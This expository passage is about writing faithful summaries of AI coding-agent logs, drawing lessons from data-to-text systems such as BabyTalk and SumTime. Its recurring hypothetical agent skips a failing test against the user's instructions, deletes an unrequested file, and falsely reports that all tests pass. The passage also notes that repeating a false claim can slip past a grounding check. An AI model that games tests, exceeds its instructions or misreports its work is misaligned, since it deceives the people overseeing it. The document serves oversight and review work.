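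If the observation at 14:00 shows no breathing tube and the one at 15:00 shows a tube in place, staff must have inserted it during that hour. This inference is safe because there is an observation on either side and only one kind of event could explain the change. But the observations don't show the exact minute, and they can't rule out that staff removed the tube and put it back within the hour.

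Suppose event 9 were missing from the refund log. One test fails at event 6, and one test is skipped at event 10. A program could safely infer that the test's status changed between the two runs, but not that the agent changed it, because many test programs let a test skip itself under certain conditions, such as a particular version of a package. The agent had just installed a package.

Human experts already have a good way of marking such inferences. The doctor who described the blood-pressure data wrote "I suspect that dopamine has been started" and gave the steady rise as the reason. Readers could tell that this was a guess and judge the grounds for it. A nursing summary could likewise give the range and mention the gap: "intubated between 14:00 and 15:00 (time not recorded)". For the incomplete refund log, a suitable text would be:

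> One test was failing after the second edit and one was skipped in the final run. The log does not show what caused the change.

Inferences about an agent's motives need more caution. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarize coding agents' logs, instructing it to describe observable actions and edits without inferring correctness or unobserved reasoning. The summaries feed a statistical model that estimates how well agents would score on a full set of tasks, so leaving out verdicts makes sense there. The rule is too strict for a user deciding whether to accept code. "The failing test never passed" is a judgement about correctness, but it follows from events 6, 9 and 10. Nothing in the log supports "The agent skipped the test to deceive you", since the agent may have meant to come back to it.

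Software bugs, as well as gaps, can cause wrong statements. When nurses tried BT-Nurse on the ward, 46 of their comments concerned incorrect content. Hunter and colleagues traced some of these to errors in the patient record but most to software bugs. For example, BT-Nurse sometimes listed problems that staff had already resolved, because it misread a database table. The converters that prepare agent logs for summarizing can have similar bugs, so a developer who finds a false statement should check the converter as well as the language model.

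### Separating the agent's words from its results

An agent log includes the agent's own account of its work, so a summarizing program needs a label on each part of the log showing who produced it.

The staged pipeline from Vineis and colleagues, described earlier, classifies the agent's reflections and tool inputs as internal evidence, and tool outputs and error messages as external evidence. In the refund log, the test results at event 10 are external evidence, and any reasoning the agent had written about them would be internal.

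An edit such as event 9 has a tool input, which contains the change the agent asked for, and a tool output, which shows whether the change went through. Although the agent wrote the input, it is excellent evidence of what the agent tried to do, because the software acted on it. It doesn't reliably show that the attempt worked.

External evidence also has weaknesses. An agent with a command shell can run a command that prints "48 tests passed", and the shell will return those words as tool output. A sub-agent's report often reaches the lead agent as a tool result, but it is still the sub-agent's claim about its own work. Event 10 is a real test result, but the agent had just changed the tests. A label that records only whether text came from a tool will therefore miss some claims. For important findings, the program should also check who wrote the content and whether the agent had altered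 what the tool measured.

### Comparing behaviour with evidence

For each requirement in the user's request, the pipeline records whether the agent's next action treats the requirement as met, whether internal evidence supports that, and whether external evidence does. These three yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations. The examples below all concern the requirement that test_refund passes, and most are variations on the refund log.

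| Agent acts as if the test passes | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully Grounded | The agent notes that the test passes, the output confirms it, and the agent finishes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self Grounded | The agent notes that the test passes and finishes, but no output confirms it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally Grounded | The output shows a pass, and the agent finishes without comment |
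| No | No | No | Genuine Gap | The test still fails at event 6, and the agent keeps working |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent reports success with nothing to support it |
| No | Yes | No | Missed Internal Evidence | The agent notes that the test passes but keeps trying to fix it |
| No | No | Yes | Missed External Evidence | The output shows a pass, but the agent keeps trying to fix it |
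| No | Yes | Yes | Missed Recognition | The agent notes the pass, the output confirms it, and the agent still keeps trying |

Vineis and colleagues count the first four combinations as concordant, meaning that the agent's behaviour fits the evidence, and the last four as mismatches. A requirement's label can change from step to step, for example from Genuine Gap for most of a run to Fully Grounded near the end.

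Event 12 is a mismatch because the agent treats test_refund as passing, although the test did not run. The log also contains no earlier statement by the agent that the test passes, so the label is Ungrounded, and the summary can warn the user.

But suppose the agent had written "the refund test is fixed now" in its reasoning just before the closing report. That sentence would count as internal evidence, so the label would change to Self Grounded and the mismatch would disappear. An agent could avoid a warning by making the same false claim twice. Checking whether the cited passage implies the requirement wouldn't help, because the false sentence does imply it.

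Vineis and colleagues tested the pipeline on question answering, where accepting internal evidence is more reasonable because a model may correctly answer part of a question from memory. Accepting it makes little sense for test results, so a developer who adapts the scheme to coding agents should treat Self Grounded as a mismatch whenever a tool could have checked the claim.

The user's other requirement, that the tests stay unchanged, exposes a different limitation, because the pipeline can mark evidence only as satisfied or open. "Open" covers everything from a requirement that nobody has checked to one that the agent has plainly broken. After event 9, the evidence for this requirement is open. When the agent then finishes as if nothing were wrong, the label is again Ungrounded, so a summary based on the labels might read "there is no evidence that the tests are unchanged". That is true,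 but it greatly understates the problem when the log contains the change itself. Adding "violated" as a third value would let the program report the breach directly.

### How far to trust an agent's report

The UK AI Security Institute warned that some models are more prone than others to misreport their progress, so a reviewer should check which model produced a log before giving much weight to the model's account of its own work. Misconduct and misreporting can also occur separately. An agent can skip a test against instructions and openly admit it, or sincerely report that a fix works when it doesn't.

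To measure misreporting directly, researchers would have to compare each claim in a closing report with the external evidence in the log. One way is to use the labels above to count the requirements that are Ungrounded or Self Grounded when the agent finishes. This could overstate misreporting, because a claim without external support isn't necessarily false. The count might also differ by type of claim, since an agent that never lies about test results may still describe its code changes loosely.

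Source labels would be needed even if agents rarely cheated. If agents cheated in 1% of runs, a company with 1,000 runs a week would have about ten such runs each week. A summary based on the agents' closing reports would include only the cases where the agent admitted to cheating.

### Provenance records for agents

Provenance is a record of where each item came from and how it relates to others. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on provenance and propose labelling each link in such a record by its origin. An instrumented link comes from the software that runs the agent, such as a record that a test command produced a certain output. An inferred link is a later judgement by a person or a model. A declared link is the agent's own assertion, such as a citation it attaches to a claim, and Wang and colleagues consider it the weakest kind. A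 derived link is one that a program computes from the rest of the record.

They also treat an agent's stated reasoning as a declaration. A model may cite a passage it never used, or act on a stored memory it never mentions. A summary should therefore present the reasoning as the agent's explanation of its actions, not as their established cause.

Wang and colleagues distinguish influence from support, which fits the refund log well. A tool output can lead an agent to make a claim without justifying it. The result at event 10 showed no failures, which presumably led the agent to report that all tests pass, but one test was skipped, so the result does not support the report. A summary that joined the two events with "so" or "therefore" would make the test output seem to support the agent's claim.

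Most agent logs list events in order but leave out the links between them. *AgentTrails*, a prototype by Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), reconstructs these links afterwards. It first looks for exact matches, such as a file path or identifier that appears in the output of one tool call and the input of a later one. It then collects weaker hints, such as shared search terms, and stores them as candidate links. Finally, a language model can propose changes, which the program accepts only if they refer to real items and keep causes before effects. The program keeps the three kinds of link distinct, so a reader can see which ones rest on an exact match.

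The deletion at event 11 shows why this is useful. The deleted file, backup/refund_old.py, shares the word "refund" with the file the agent edited, and its name suggests an older copy. This makes a link between the two files plausible but doesn't prove it. A summary should give the file's name and perhaps add that it looks like a backup. It shouldn't say that the agent deleted "the backup of refund.py" unless the log shows that it did.

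Wu and colleagues have so far marked the correct links by hand in only ten logs, 234 links in all, and describe their early results as promising. Until there is a fuller evaluation, it is better to use reconstructed links to guide a reader through the log than to support firm claims about what depended on what.

For most readers, the origin labels can disappear into ordinary wording. A summary of the refund log might contain this passage:

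> The agent reported that all tests pass (event 12). In the last test run, 47 tests passed and 1 was skipped (event 10). The agent had marked that test as skipped (event 9), although you had told it not to change the tests (event 1).

"Reported" marks the agent's claim, "shows" marks the tool output, and the event numbers let the user check both. The user does not need to learn a classification scheme.

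### What the log never recorded

Labelling log entries accurately doesn't recover events that were never logged. Vineis and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can explain only the behaviour and evidence in the log, as is true of any summarizer. Agent logs have an advantage over ward records that depend on someone typing, because the software usually records every tool call. But a single call can start a script that changes hundreds of files, and the log may show only the command and a final "done". A sub-agent's actions may be in a separate log that the summarizer never received.

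Summarizers should be careful when reporting that something did not happen. They can usually support "The log shows no contact with an outside server" but not "The agent did not contact any outside server," because the log may be incomplete. The difference between the two claims is small if the software logs all network traffic, but large if it logs only the agent's commands.

A log can also be inaccurate, for instance if it shows an item in a shopping cart that the browser shows as empty, or someone may have altered it. Wang and colleagues distinguish logs that are merely stored from tamper-evident logs, in which later changes can be detected, and attested logs, which come with proof of their origin. The descriptions of agent-monitoring systems they reviewed report neither protection. This may not matter to a reader who trusts whoever holds the log, but it often will to an incident investigator,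 particularly if the agent could write to the log folder.

The refund log records the deleted file's name but not its contents, which are the most important missing information. Without them, the user can't learn from any summary whether the deletion mattered. The software could have saved a copy before the agent deleted the file, which would have let the user check the contents and restore the file.

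## Choosing what to report

Even a clean, well-labelled list of events is far too long for most readers. Journalists who cover American football have a similar problem. In *Collective Content Selection for Concept-To-Text Generation*, Barzilay and Lapata (2005) compared 468 game reports with the games' official statistics and found that the reports included only about 7% of the database entries. A summary of a log with several hundred steps probably needs to leave out at least as large a share.

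Most data-to-text systems have selected what to report using rules that experts helped write. Some instead report whatever is unusual, and others learn what to include from human-written reports.

### Importance rules

BT-45 used more than importance scores to choose which events to report. According to Gkatzia, it first grouped related events into clusters and dropped the small clusters, on the assumption that they were usually irrelevant. The type and length of the summary then influenced which of the remaining events and details BT-45 kept.

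That assumption is reasonable on a ward, where a serious problem tends to lead to many measurements and treatments, but it would work badly on the refund log. The edits and test runs form a cluster of seven events, and the package install forms a cluster of two. The deletion of backup/refund_old.py isn't grouped with any other event, so the program would drop it first.

Gkatzia also points out that BT-45 did not update its scores while selecting what to report. Once a program has decided to report a fact, an event that explains the fact should become more important. If that event's score stays the same, the text may include the fact but omit the explanation. For example, "One test was skipped" would puzzle a user who wasn't told that the agent had skipped it.

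BT-Nurse, the program that summarized nursing shifts, used rules that Hunter and colleagues developed with a consultant neonatologist and a senior neonatal nurse. Some sections, such as the baby's current status, had an essentially fixed structure that the program filled in from the record. For the section on events during the shift, it picked a few that were highly significant medically and wrote a paragraph around each.

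When nurses tried BT-Nurse on the ward, they made 185 comments about its content, 109 of them about missing information. Many of these were about subjects the program was never meant to cover, such as nutrition. Even excluding those, nurses asked for more content much more often than for less.

One nurse wrote that a baby was "VERY small" and that the summary should have mentioned the size of the breathing tube, which was 2.0. BT-Nurse never reported tube size because it usually doesn't matter. But a very narrow tube blocks more easily, so the staff taking over this baby's care needed to know. A rule that ranks facts only by type, with tube size near the bottom, will always fail here. It needs a condition, such as reporting the size only when the tube is unusually small. Experts can easily add one after a complaint, but they may not think of it beforehand.

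Many facts in agent logs are important only in certain situations. The address of the database that an agent connects to is normally trivial, but it is vital if the agent was supposed to use a test copy but connected to the live customer database.

A simple calculation shows why the same fact can belong in one summary and not in another. Let p be the chance that a fact matters to the reader, L the loss if it matters and the reader doesn't know it, and c the cost of reading it. The fact is worth reporting when

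p × L > c

Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the deleted file in the refund log was needed, and that the user would then lose a working day, or 480 minutes, by not knowing about the deletion. The expected loss is 4.8 minutes, while a sentence about the deletion takes about five seconds to read. For the time-out at event 7, suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 and the loss is ten minutes. The expected loss is then 0.6 seconds, so reading a sentence about the time-out would take longer than the time it saves. These figures are invented, and nobody will know the real ones precisely, but rough guesses are enough when the expected loss and the reading time differ this much.

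### Unusual events

*Choosing the content of textual summaries of large time-series data sets* (Yu, Reiter and colleagues, 2007) describes SumTime-Turbine, a program that reduced 100 kilobytes or more of gas-turbine readings to a few sentences. It recognized patterns in the readings and selected the most significant. Gkatzia explains that it chose them using domain knowledge and how often each pattern had occurred before. Presumably, an engineer doesn't need to read about a start-up pattern that appears every morning.

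Past frequency is a risky guide to what to report from agent logs because it reflects what agents usually do, which may differ from what they should do. If a coding agent skips a failing test in one run out of three, a program that looks for rare events will treat skipped tests as normal and rank harmless oddities, like a strange file name, high.

Two other systems in Gkatzia's survey compared events with a plan or a standard instead. One used sensors and voice recordings to help children with complex communication needs tell the story of their school day. It counted events as unexpected if, for example, they departed from the child's timetable, and it selected five events out of twelve. The other, ScubaText, compared a diver's actual dive with the one a safety model recommended.

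For an agent, the user's instructions can serve as the timetable, and an organization's security rules can serve as the safety model. Compared against these, event 9 in the refund log stands out even if agents often skip tests.

In 2003 the SumTime team chose what to report using the maxims of the philosopher Paul Grice. According to Grice, cooperative speakers say what is true, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and speak clearly. Gkatzia describes how the team applied each maxim to data. To be truthful, for example, the team drew trend lines between actual values. A best-fit line through the Shetland wind predictions would run from 12.25 to 19 knots, although the predictions start at 12 and end at 20. To judge relevance, the team used a model of the particular user.

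Grice's maxims also help explain why omissions mislead. Readers who assume a summary contains everything they need will infer that there was nothing else to report. "In the final run, 47 tests passed" is true of the refund log, but most readers would conclude that there were only 47 tests.

### Learning from human reports

Rules take a lot of work to write, and a new domain needs new ones. Barzilay and Lapata instead had a program learn what to report from the football reports. It treated an entry as reported if its names and numbers matched those in a sentence. In five games that an expert had also matched by hand, the program found 47 of the expert's 52 pairs, plus three that the expert had not matched. Journalists had used about 60% of the passing records but only 3% of the play-by-play entries.

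A program could learn to judge each entry separately, but journalists often choose entries together. If both quarterbacks score, for instance, it would be odd to give passing statistics for only one of them. Barzilay and Lapata therefore considered all the entries at once. Each entry x has a score for inclusion, in(x), and a score for omission, out(x), and some pairs of entries have a link. The program looks for the selection with the lowest total cost:

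cost = Σ out(x) for every entry included + Σ in(x) for every entry omitted + Σ link(x, y) for every linked pair with one entry included and the other omitted

Suppose the inclusion scores in the refund log are 0.8 for event 9 (the agent skips the test), 0.4 for event 10 (the final test run) and 0.1 for event 7 (the time-out), and that events 9 and 10 have a link of 0.5. For simplicity, let each omission score be one minus the inclusion score.

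| Events included | Cost from the scores | Cost of splitting the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 9 only | 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| None | 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| 7, 9 and 10 | 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 | 0 | 1.7 |

Without the link, reporting only event 9 would have the lowest penalty, 0.7. The link adds event 10, which improves the summary because the user learns both what the agent did and how it affected the test results.

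Three events allow only eight selections, but 500 events allow 2⁵⁰⁰, far too many to try. The problem is equivalent to finding a minimum cut, which computers can do quickly and exactly. It can be pictured as two posts marked "include" and "omit", with every event tied to both by strings as strong as its two scores, and linked events tied to each other. The program finds the set of strings with the lowest total strength that can be cut to separate the posts. Each event stays connected to only one post, which determines whether it is included or omitted.

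On 68 games held out from training, 53% of the entries the program selected also appeared in the journalists' reports, and it selected 77% of the entries the journalists had used. When it chose each entry separately, the figures were 45% and 62%. Choosing entries together raised the F-score, which combines the two measures, from 49.75 to 60.15.

Links can also cause the program to omit an important event. Suppose event 10 had an inclusion score of only 0.1 and its link to event 9 were 0.7. Leaving event 7 aside, the total penalty would be 1.1 for reporting both events, 1.0 for reporting event 9 alone, and only 0.9 for omitting both. The program would therefore omit both, and the summary would not mention the skipped test. To prevent this, a developer can give some events such a high inclusion score that omitting them never produces the lowest penalty.

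The method can't express that one of several similar events is enough, because links can only keep events together. If an agent runs the same tests 40 times, the links between those runs would tend to make the summary include all of them or none.

Sequences of events may also be better units to select than single events. Lareau, Dras and Dale were developing a program to generate commentary on Australian Football League games. They observed that such commentary often condenses a series of events into one description, so they looked for sequences worth reporting. A failing test, an edit to a test file and a run with no failures are all ordinary events in a coding log, but in that order they suggest that the agent may have disabled a test it couldn't get to pass.

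The main obstacle for agent logs is the lack of examples to learn from. The football researchers could download hundreds of professional reports, but few organizations are likely to have a comparable collection of carefully written reviews of agent runs. Even a large collection might contain only one or two cases of an agent deleting customer data, for example, which is too few for a program to learn from.

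### Where BT-45's selection failed

Reiter and colleagues broke down the clinicians' scores, which reward appropriate actions and penalize inappropriate ones, by the main action that each case required.

| Main action required | Human text | BT-45 text |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust monitoring equipment | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Manage temperature | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| No action | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Remove breathing tube | 0.14 | 0.12 |
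| Adjust air pressure support (CPAP) | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Adjust ventilation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Clear airway by suction | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Support blood pressure | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The human texts averaged 0.39 overall and BT-45's averaged 0.34, but the results were uneven across actions. The figures for individual actions are rough because there were only 24 cases, or about three per action. Still, BT-45 matched the human texts when the baby needed help with breathing or blood pressure, which makes sense because its importance rules were designed to pick out that kind of medical problem.

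BT-45 did worst when the equipment needed adjusting, because its rules ranked artefacts as unimportant. It also handled temperature poorly, because it treated the baby's core and peripheral temperatures as separate subjects, although staff need to compare them. Its texts contained 18 paragraphs that mentioned only one of the two temperatures, compared with three in the human texts.

When the right decision was to do nothing, BT-45 scored 0.43, against 0.61 for the human texts. A program that selects events has little to report when little has happened. Staff needed an overview of the whole period, such as "He is warm centrally" in one of the human texts, but BT-45 gave only a starting value, "Core Temperature (T1) = 36.4".

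An earlier design, proposed by Sripada, Reiter and colleagues in *A Two-stage Model for Content Determination*, might have helped. The program first builds a qualitative overview of the whole data set, then uses both the overview and the data to produce the summary. With the overview, it can judge an event in light of what happened later. In the refund log, the edit at event 5 is still in the code, so it matters more than it would if the agent had later undone it.

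The "no action" result is especially relevant to agents because most of their runs may need no action from the reviewer. If a summary of a clean run lists only its five highest-scoring events, the reviewer may mistake a harmless retry for a problem. A better summary would first state that the agent finished the task, the required tests passed, and the agent changed only the files it was asked to change.

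Reiter and colleagues also compared the events that BT-45 and the human writers mentioned in each case. The average similarity was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they considered low. The share of events in common can be higher than this score, because their measure, MASI, cuts that share to a third when each text mentions events that the other lacks.

More importantly, similarity did not predict usefulness. BT-45's texts did not do significantly better relative to the human texts when their choice of events was closer to the human writer's. A weak relationship could have gone unnoticed in 24 cases, but the result is a good reason not to judge summaries by how closely they match an expert's. Developers would have a better chance of improving a system if they could connect readers' performance to properties of the text, as Gatt and Portet (2009) point out in *Text content and task performance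 in the evaluation*, but overlap with human content does not seem to be such a property.

This can happen with the refund log. Suppose an expert's summary uses events 1, 9, 10, 11 and 12. A program that selects events 1, 10 and 12 matches three of the expert's choices, and one that selects only events 9 and 11 matches two. But the user would learn about both the skipped test and the deletion from the second program's summary, while the first would leave out the deletion and who skipped the test.

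### Different summaries for different decisions

In *An Introduction to Content Determination*, Casamayor and Mellish distinguish bottom-up selection, which starts from the data and works out what is interesting, from top-down selection, which starts from the text's purpose and looks for content to serve it. BT-45 worked mostly bottom-up.

For agent logs, the reviewer's decision is a better starting point. A manager who wants to know how much work is left could receive this summary of the refund log:

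> The refund bug is not fixed. The agent edited refund.py twice, but test_refund still failed, so the agent skipped the test. The other 47 tests pass.

A safety evaluator could receive this one:

> The agent skipped test_refund (event 9), although the user had ruled out changes to the tests (event 1). It also deleted backup/refund_old.py without being asked (event 11). It then reported that all tests pass, without mentioning the skipped test (event 12).

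Both summaries are faithful, and both mention the skipped test, the manager's because it means the work is unfinished and the evaluator's because it means the agent broke an instruction. The manager's summary can leave out the deletion only if someone else will read about it. A user deciding whether to accept the code needs most of both summaries.

People who use the same data may disagree on what matters. Gkatzia reports that lecturers and students preferred different content in summaries of student feedback. A developer who asks only one group of reviewers what to include may build a summary that doesn't suit the others.

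Reiter and colleagues considered having BT-45 make its own diagnosis first and then adjust its text, depending on whether the diagnosis called for treating the baby or adjusting the sensors. They were unsure whether this was desirable or even feasible. The same approach could be dangerous with agent logs, because a program that wrongly classified a run as harmless would leave out the evidence that might have led the reviewer to disagree. It is simpler and safer to ask the reviewer what the summary is for.

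*From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, describes a method for reviewing long agent runs. Experts first decide what the evaluation is meant to show, what counts as success and which milestones matter. Software then scans the logs and gives reviewers key decision points, a narrative of the run and evidence with links to the source. The abstract leaves open whether the extracted signals are valid and whether the method transfers to other tasks.

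### What importance scores tend to miss

Some of the most important facts about an agent run are unlikely to get a high score, and some have no log entry to score.

Irreversible actions are often short and uneventful. A deletion can be a single command, with no error or output, among hundreds of longer entries. A program can look for commands that delete or overwrite files, send messages, make payments or publish something, but whether an action is reversible also depends on context. Nobody can reliably take back an email, but a user can easily restore a deleted file if version control software has kept a copy. The program should therefore check for a copy before deciding how prominently to report a deletion.

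A breached instruction involves at least two entries, the instruction and the action that breaches it. Event 9 looks like an ordinary edit until the program compares it with event 1. In a long run, the instruction may be hundreds of entries earlier, or in a system prompt that the user has never seen. An instruction would get a low score on its own because the user already knows it, so the program needs to link the breach to the instruction. The program should also check for later messages that change the instruction. If the user had written "skip that test for now" after event 6, event 9 would not have been a breach.

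Checks that the agent never ran leave no entry in the log. A program can find them only by comparing the log with a list of expected checks, and that list has to come from the task or the reader, because the number of things an agent did not do is unlimited. For the refund log, one expected check might be that the agent searches for other code that uses a file before deleting the file. The summary could then include the sentence "The log shows no search for other uses of refund_old.py before the deletion".

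A search that finds nothing leaves an entry in the log, but the entry looks unimportant because its output is empty. If the agent had searched the code for "refund_old" just before event 11 and found no results, that search would be the best evidence in the log that the deletion was safe. A summary that mentioned the deletion but not the search would be unfair to the agent.

An empty result can also mean that the agent misspelled the name or searched the wrong folder. The summary should therefore state what the search covered, as in "The agent searched the src folder for 'refund_old' and found no uses." It should do the same for the summarizing program's own searches, since "No files deleted" may be wrong if the program looked for only one kind of delete command.

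### Must-report lists

The simplest protection against such omissions is a fixed list of things that every summary must report if they occur, as BabyTalk did with surgical operations. A list for coding agents might start like this:

| Must report | How a program can find it | Refund log |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted or overwritten files | Check file commands and compare the folders before and after the run | backup/refund_old.py |
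| Changed, skipped or removed tests | Check edits to test files and the counts in test output | test_refund skipped |
| Breached instructions | Compare each instruction with the agent's actions | Event 9 breaches event 1 |
| Expected checks that never ran | Compare a list of checks with the commands in the log | No search for other uses of the deleted file |
| Unsupported claims in the closing report | Compare each claim with the tool output | "All tests pass" |

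A list of what every summary must report helps include rare events that a learned program might omit, either because it had too few examples of them or because more typical content filled the limited space. Ordinary code can enforce parts of the list, such as comparing folders. Perhaps the greatest benefit is that readers can learn from what a summary doesn't mention. If they know that every summary reports deleted files, and this one mentions none, they can infer that the program found none.

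One objection is that nobody can list in advance everything worth reporting. The nurse commented on the tube only after the program was on the ward. Gkatzia notes that rule-based systems work well in small domains but need more rules as the domain grows more complex. An agent with a command shell has a very large domain.

Lists also make every summary longer. Fifteen items at ten words each add 150 words, or 36 seconds of reading at 250 words a minute. For a company with 1,000 runs a week, that is ten hours of reading a week, most of it to confirm that nothing happened. Reviewers would soon learn to skip the list, even when it contained something important.

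A summary can avoid most of this problem by describing only the items that occurred and covering the rest in one sentence, such as "The other 12 checks found nothing". Code should write that sentence only if all 12 checks ran, and otherwise name the ones that did not run. The program can also reserve space for one or two other events that depart from the user's instructions or from what the task seemed to require, to catch some of what the list doesn't anticipate. When reviewers ask for a missing fact, the developer can add it with a condition so that it appears only when it is likely to matter, as the tube size did for a very small baby.

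## Order, time, cause and choice of words

After choosing the events, a program has to order them and put them into words. It can mislead readers even if every sentence is true, because readers connect each sentence with the one before.

Reiter (2022) gives an example from BabyTalk in *Pragmatic correctness is a challenge for NLG*. Doctors who read "The nurse gave the baby morphine. The baby's core temperature increased" often concluded that the morphine had caused the rise. Reiter calls such a text semantically correct, because both statements are true, but pragmatically misleading if no causal link exists. When he and Craig Thomson invited other researchers to submit automatic accuracy checkers, none of the checkers detected such errors.

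The refund log can produce the same effect: "The package install timed out. The agent marked the failing test as skipped." Both events happened in that order, but nothing in the log connects them.

### Missing steps and misleading times

BT-45's confusing report that blood oxygen fell to 8.1 and then to 9.3 is an example of what Reiter and colleagues call a problem of continuity, by analogy with film-making, where scenes shot weeks apart have to fit together for the viewer. Leaving event 4 out of the refund log causes the same problem:

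> At first, one test failed. The agent edited refund.py twice, and the number of failures fell to one.

Without event 4, a reader can't tell whether a number is wrong or a step is missing. Restoring it makes the text clear: "Failures rose from one to three after the first edit and returned to one after the second."

A program can catch most of these cases by comparing the starting value of each reported change with the last value the text gave for the same quantity. If they differ, the text needs the missing step. This check may be too strict for sentences that are far apart. One of the human texts said that a baby's toe temperature fell to 35.4 and, some way further on, that it fell to 35.7, and none of the clinicians complained. Reiter and colleagues suspected that readers mind less when the two events are far apart in the text and in time.

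BT-45 could also give misleading times. It treated repeated attempts at a procedure as one event and dated that event by the first attempt. This was reasonable for the failed line insertion that began at 13:53. But if the last attempt, at 14:08, had succeeded, BT-45 would have written "After three attempts, at 13.53 a peripheral venous line was inserted successfully". Readers would have thought the line went in at 13:53, 15 minutes before it actually did.

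Verbs such as "insert" and "install" describe actions with an endpoint, and readers assume that the time given is when the action finished. Suppose the package install in the refund log timed out at 10:20 and the retry worked at 10:31. "After two attempts, the agent installed the package at 10:20" would mislead an investigator who wanted to know whether a job at 10:25 had used the package. The program should give the time of success for a completed action and the whole period for one that the agent abandoned.

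### What makes a summary a narrative

Two discourse analysts, Andy McKinlay and Chris McVittie, compared some of BT-45's texts with the human ones for Reiter and colleagues. Their main comment was that the human texts had much better narrative structure. They meant narrative in the linguist William Labov's sense, a story-like account of real events that also includes material to help listeners make sense of them. This material includes an abstract that gives the point at the start, evaluation that shows why the events matter, and explanation that shows how they are connected.

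BT-45's text about the failed line insertion began with a list of seven readings and ended with "Previously the baby had been examined", an event from about 20 minutes before the end of the period. The human text ended with the baby's condition at 14:10. The human writers also organized their texts around bodily systems, such as breathing or temperature, whereas BT-45 grouped related measurements only as a secondary step.

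A summary of the refund log with BT-45's faults might read as follows:

One of the 48 tests was failing. The agent edited refund.py twice. No test failed in the final run. There had been a time-out. One test was skipped. The user had previously ruled out changes to the tests.

Every statement is true, but the text separates the skipped test from the absence of failures, and neither makes sense without the other. It also mentions the user's instruction last, as if it were an afterthought, and never gives the outcome.

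The missing elements add only a few sentences:

| Element | What it gives the reader | Refund log |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | The outcome | "The agent did not get test_refund to pass." |
| Evaluation | Why an event matters | "It marked the test as skipped, although you had told it not to change the tests." |
| Explanation | How events are connected | "The final run had no failures, but it did not include test_refund." |
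| Conclusion | How things stand now | "Both edits are still in refund.py, and the agent has deleted backup/refund_old.py." |

The evidence that narrative helps is suggestive. Clinicians made better decisions with the human-written texts, but those texts also contained different facts, and the experiment didn't test the same facts with and without a narrative structure. The doctors who worked with the BabyTalk team believed that stories were valuable and complained that visual displays lacked them. An abstract and a conclusion take little effort to add and carry little risk, but explanations are riskier because they require identifying causes.

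### Causes that the log does not record

BT-45 wrote that a baby's oxygen saturation dropped and that "as a result" the oxygen supply was set to 50%. The ward record gives the time of the new setting but no reason for it. The human writers joined the same two events with "and", but the researchers had asked them to leave out explicit medical interpretation. The causal link was probably correct, since staff normally give more oxygen when saturation drops, and BT-45's builders had supplied it with medical knowledge of that kind.

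A language model has read a great many stories about programmers, and could easily turn the refund log into another one:

> After struggling with the bug, the agent lost patience when a package install timed out and skipped the test to finish the job.

This is easier to follow than a list of events, and it may be true. But the log doesn't record any impatience, any connection between the time-out and the skipped test, or the agent's reason for skipping it. Even "test_refund still failed, so the agent skipped it", which most reviewers would accept, attributes a motive to the agent, so "the agent then skipped it" is safer.

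Readers infer causes even when a summary leaves out words like "so" and "because". Oberlander and Lascarides, in *Preventing False Temporal Implicatures*, compare "Max stood up. John greeted him" with "Max fell. John pushed him". Readers assume that John greeted Max after he stood up, but that John pushed Max before he fell, because they know that pushing people makes them fall. Time words can also suggest a cause. Moens and Steedman (1988), in *Temporal Ontology and Temporal Reference*, discuss how "when" suggests that one event caused another or made it possible, as in "When John left, Sue cried".

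Oberlander and Lascarides give two reasons why strict chronological order isn't enough. It can hide the main event, as in a story about a fight where readers learn only in the last sentence that somebody died. A chronological summary of an agent's run would likewise leave the outcome until the end. Chronological order also doesn't guarantee that readers will make the right connections. If Max switches off a light and the room is dark, most people infer that the room is dark because he did so, but only because they know about lights. A programmer who reads "The agent marked test_refund as skipped. No test failed in the final run" will see that no test failed partly because one was skipped. Someone who doesn't know that skipped tests can't fail may take the result as good news.

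One solution, which builds on work by Joshi and colleagues, is to work out what the reader is likely to infer from a sentence before using it, and to change the sentence if the inference would be false. Suppose someone asks whether Sam is an associate professor. "Yes" would be true, but most associate professors are tenured and Sam isn't, so a better answer is "Yes, but he is not tenured". Similarly, if the final run left out test_refund, a summary that says "No test failed in the final run" should add "but it did not include test_refund".

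Oberlander and Lascarides worked this out in formal logic, which would be hard to apply to everything an agent can do. A developer could approximate it with a second language model that reads only the draft summary and lists the order and causes it infers for the events. A program could then compare that list with the log. This might work well, but the second model would have to make the same mistakes as a human reader, and a model with extensive knowledge of software may not.

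Sometimes the log supports a causal claim. One test failed before the first edit to refund.py and three failed after it, with no other recorded change in between. If the tests always give the same result on the same code, the edit caused the new failures. But some tests fail at random, so the summary should say only "After the first edit, three tests failed" unless the agent undid the edit and ran the tests again.

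Position also affects how readers interpret facts. *Accuracy Errors Go Beyond Getting Facts Wrong* (Reiter, 2020) describes an annotator who objected to a basketball report that mentioned a player's eight points immediately after the team's top scorer. The placement suggested he was a key player, although five teammates had scored more. Putting the package time-out in the second sentence of a refund summary would likewise make it seem important.

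Another of Reiter's examples applies directly to runs with several agents. A report said that six Suns players had scored at least ten points, then continued "Mike Conley led the way with 24 points", but Conley played for the other team. Similarly, if a summary reads "A sub-agent edited refund.py. The test file also changed", most readers will assume the sub-agent made both changes. The program should name who made each change, even if this sounds repetitive.

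### How forecasters and readers understood the same words

The SumTime team wanted its weather program to use time phrases as forecasters did, so it had to find out what forecasters meant by them. In *Learning the Meaning and Usage of Time Phrases*, Reiter and Sripada matched 2,539 phrases from wind forecasts by five professionals to the predictions they seemed to describe. If a forecast gave a south-south-westerly wind of 10–14 knots "by midday", for example, they looked for the time at which the data showed such a wind. For phrases whose meaning was already clear, such as "by midnight", the method gave the expected time in 86% of cases.

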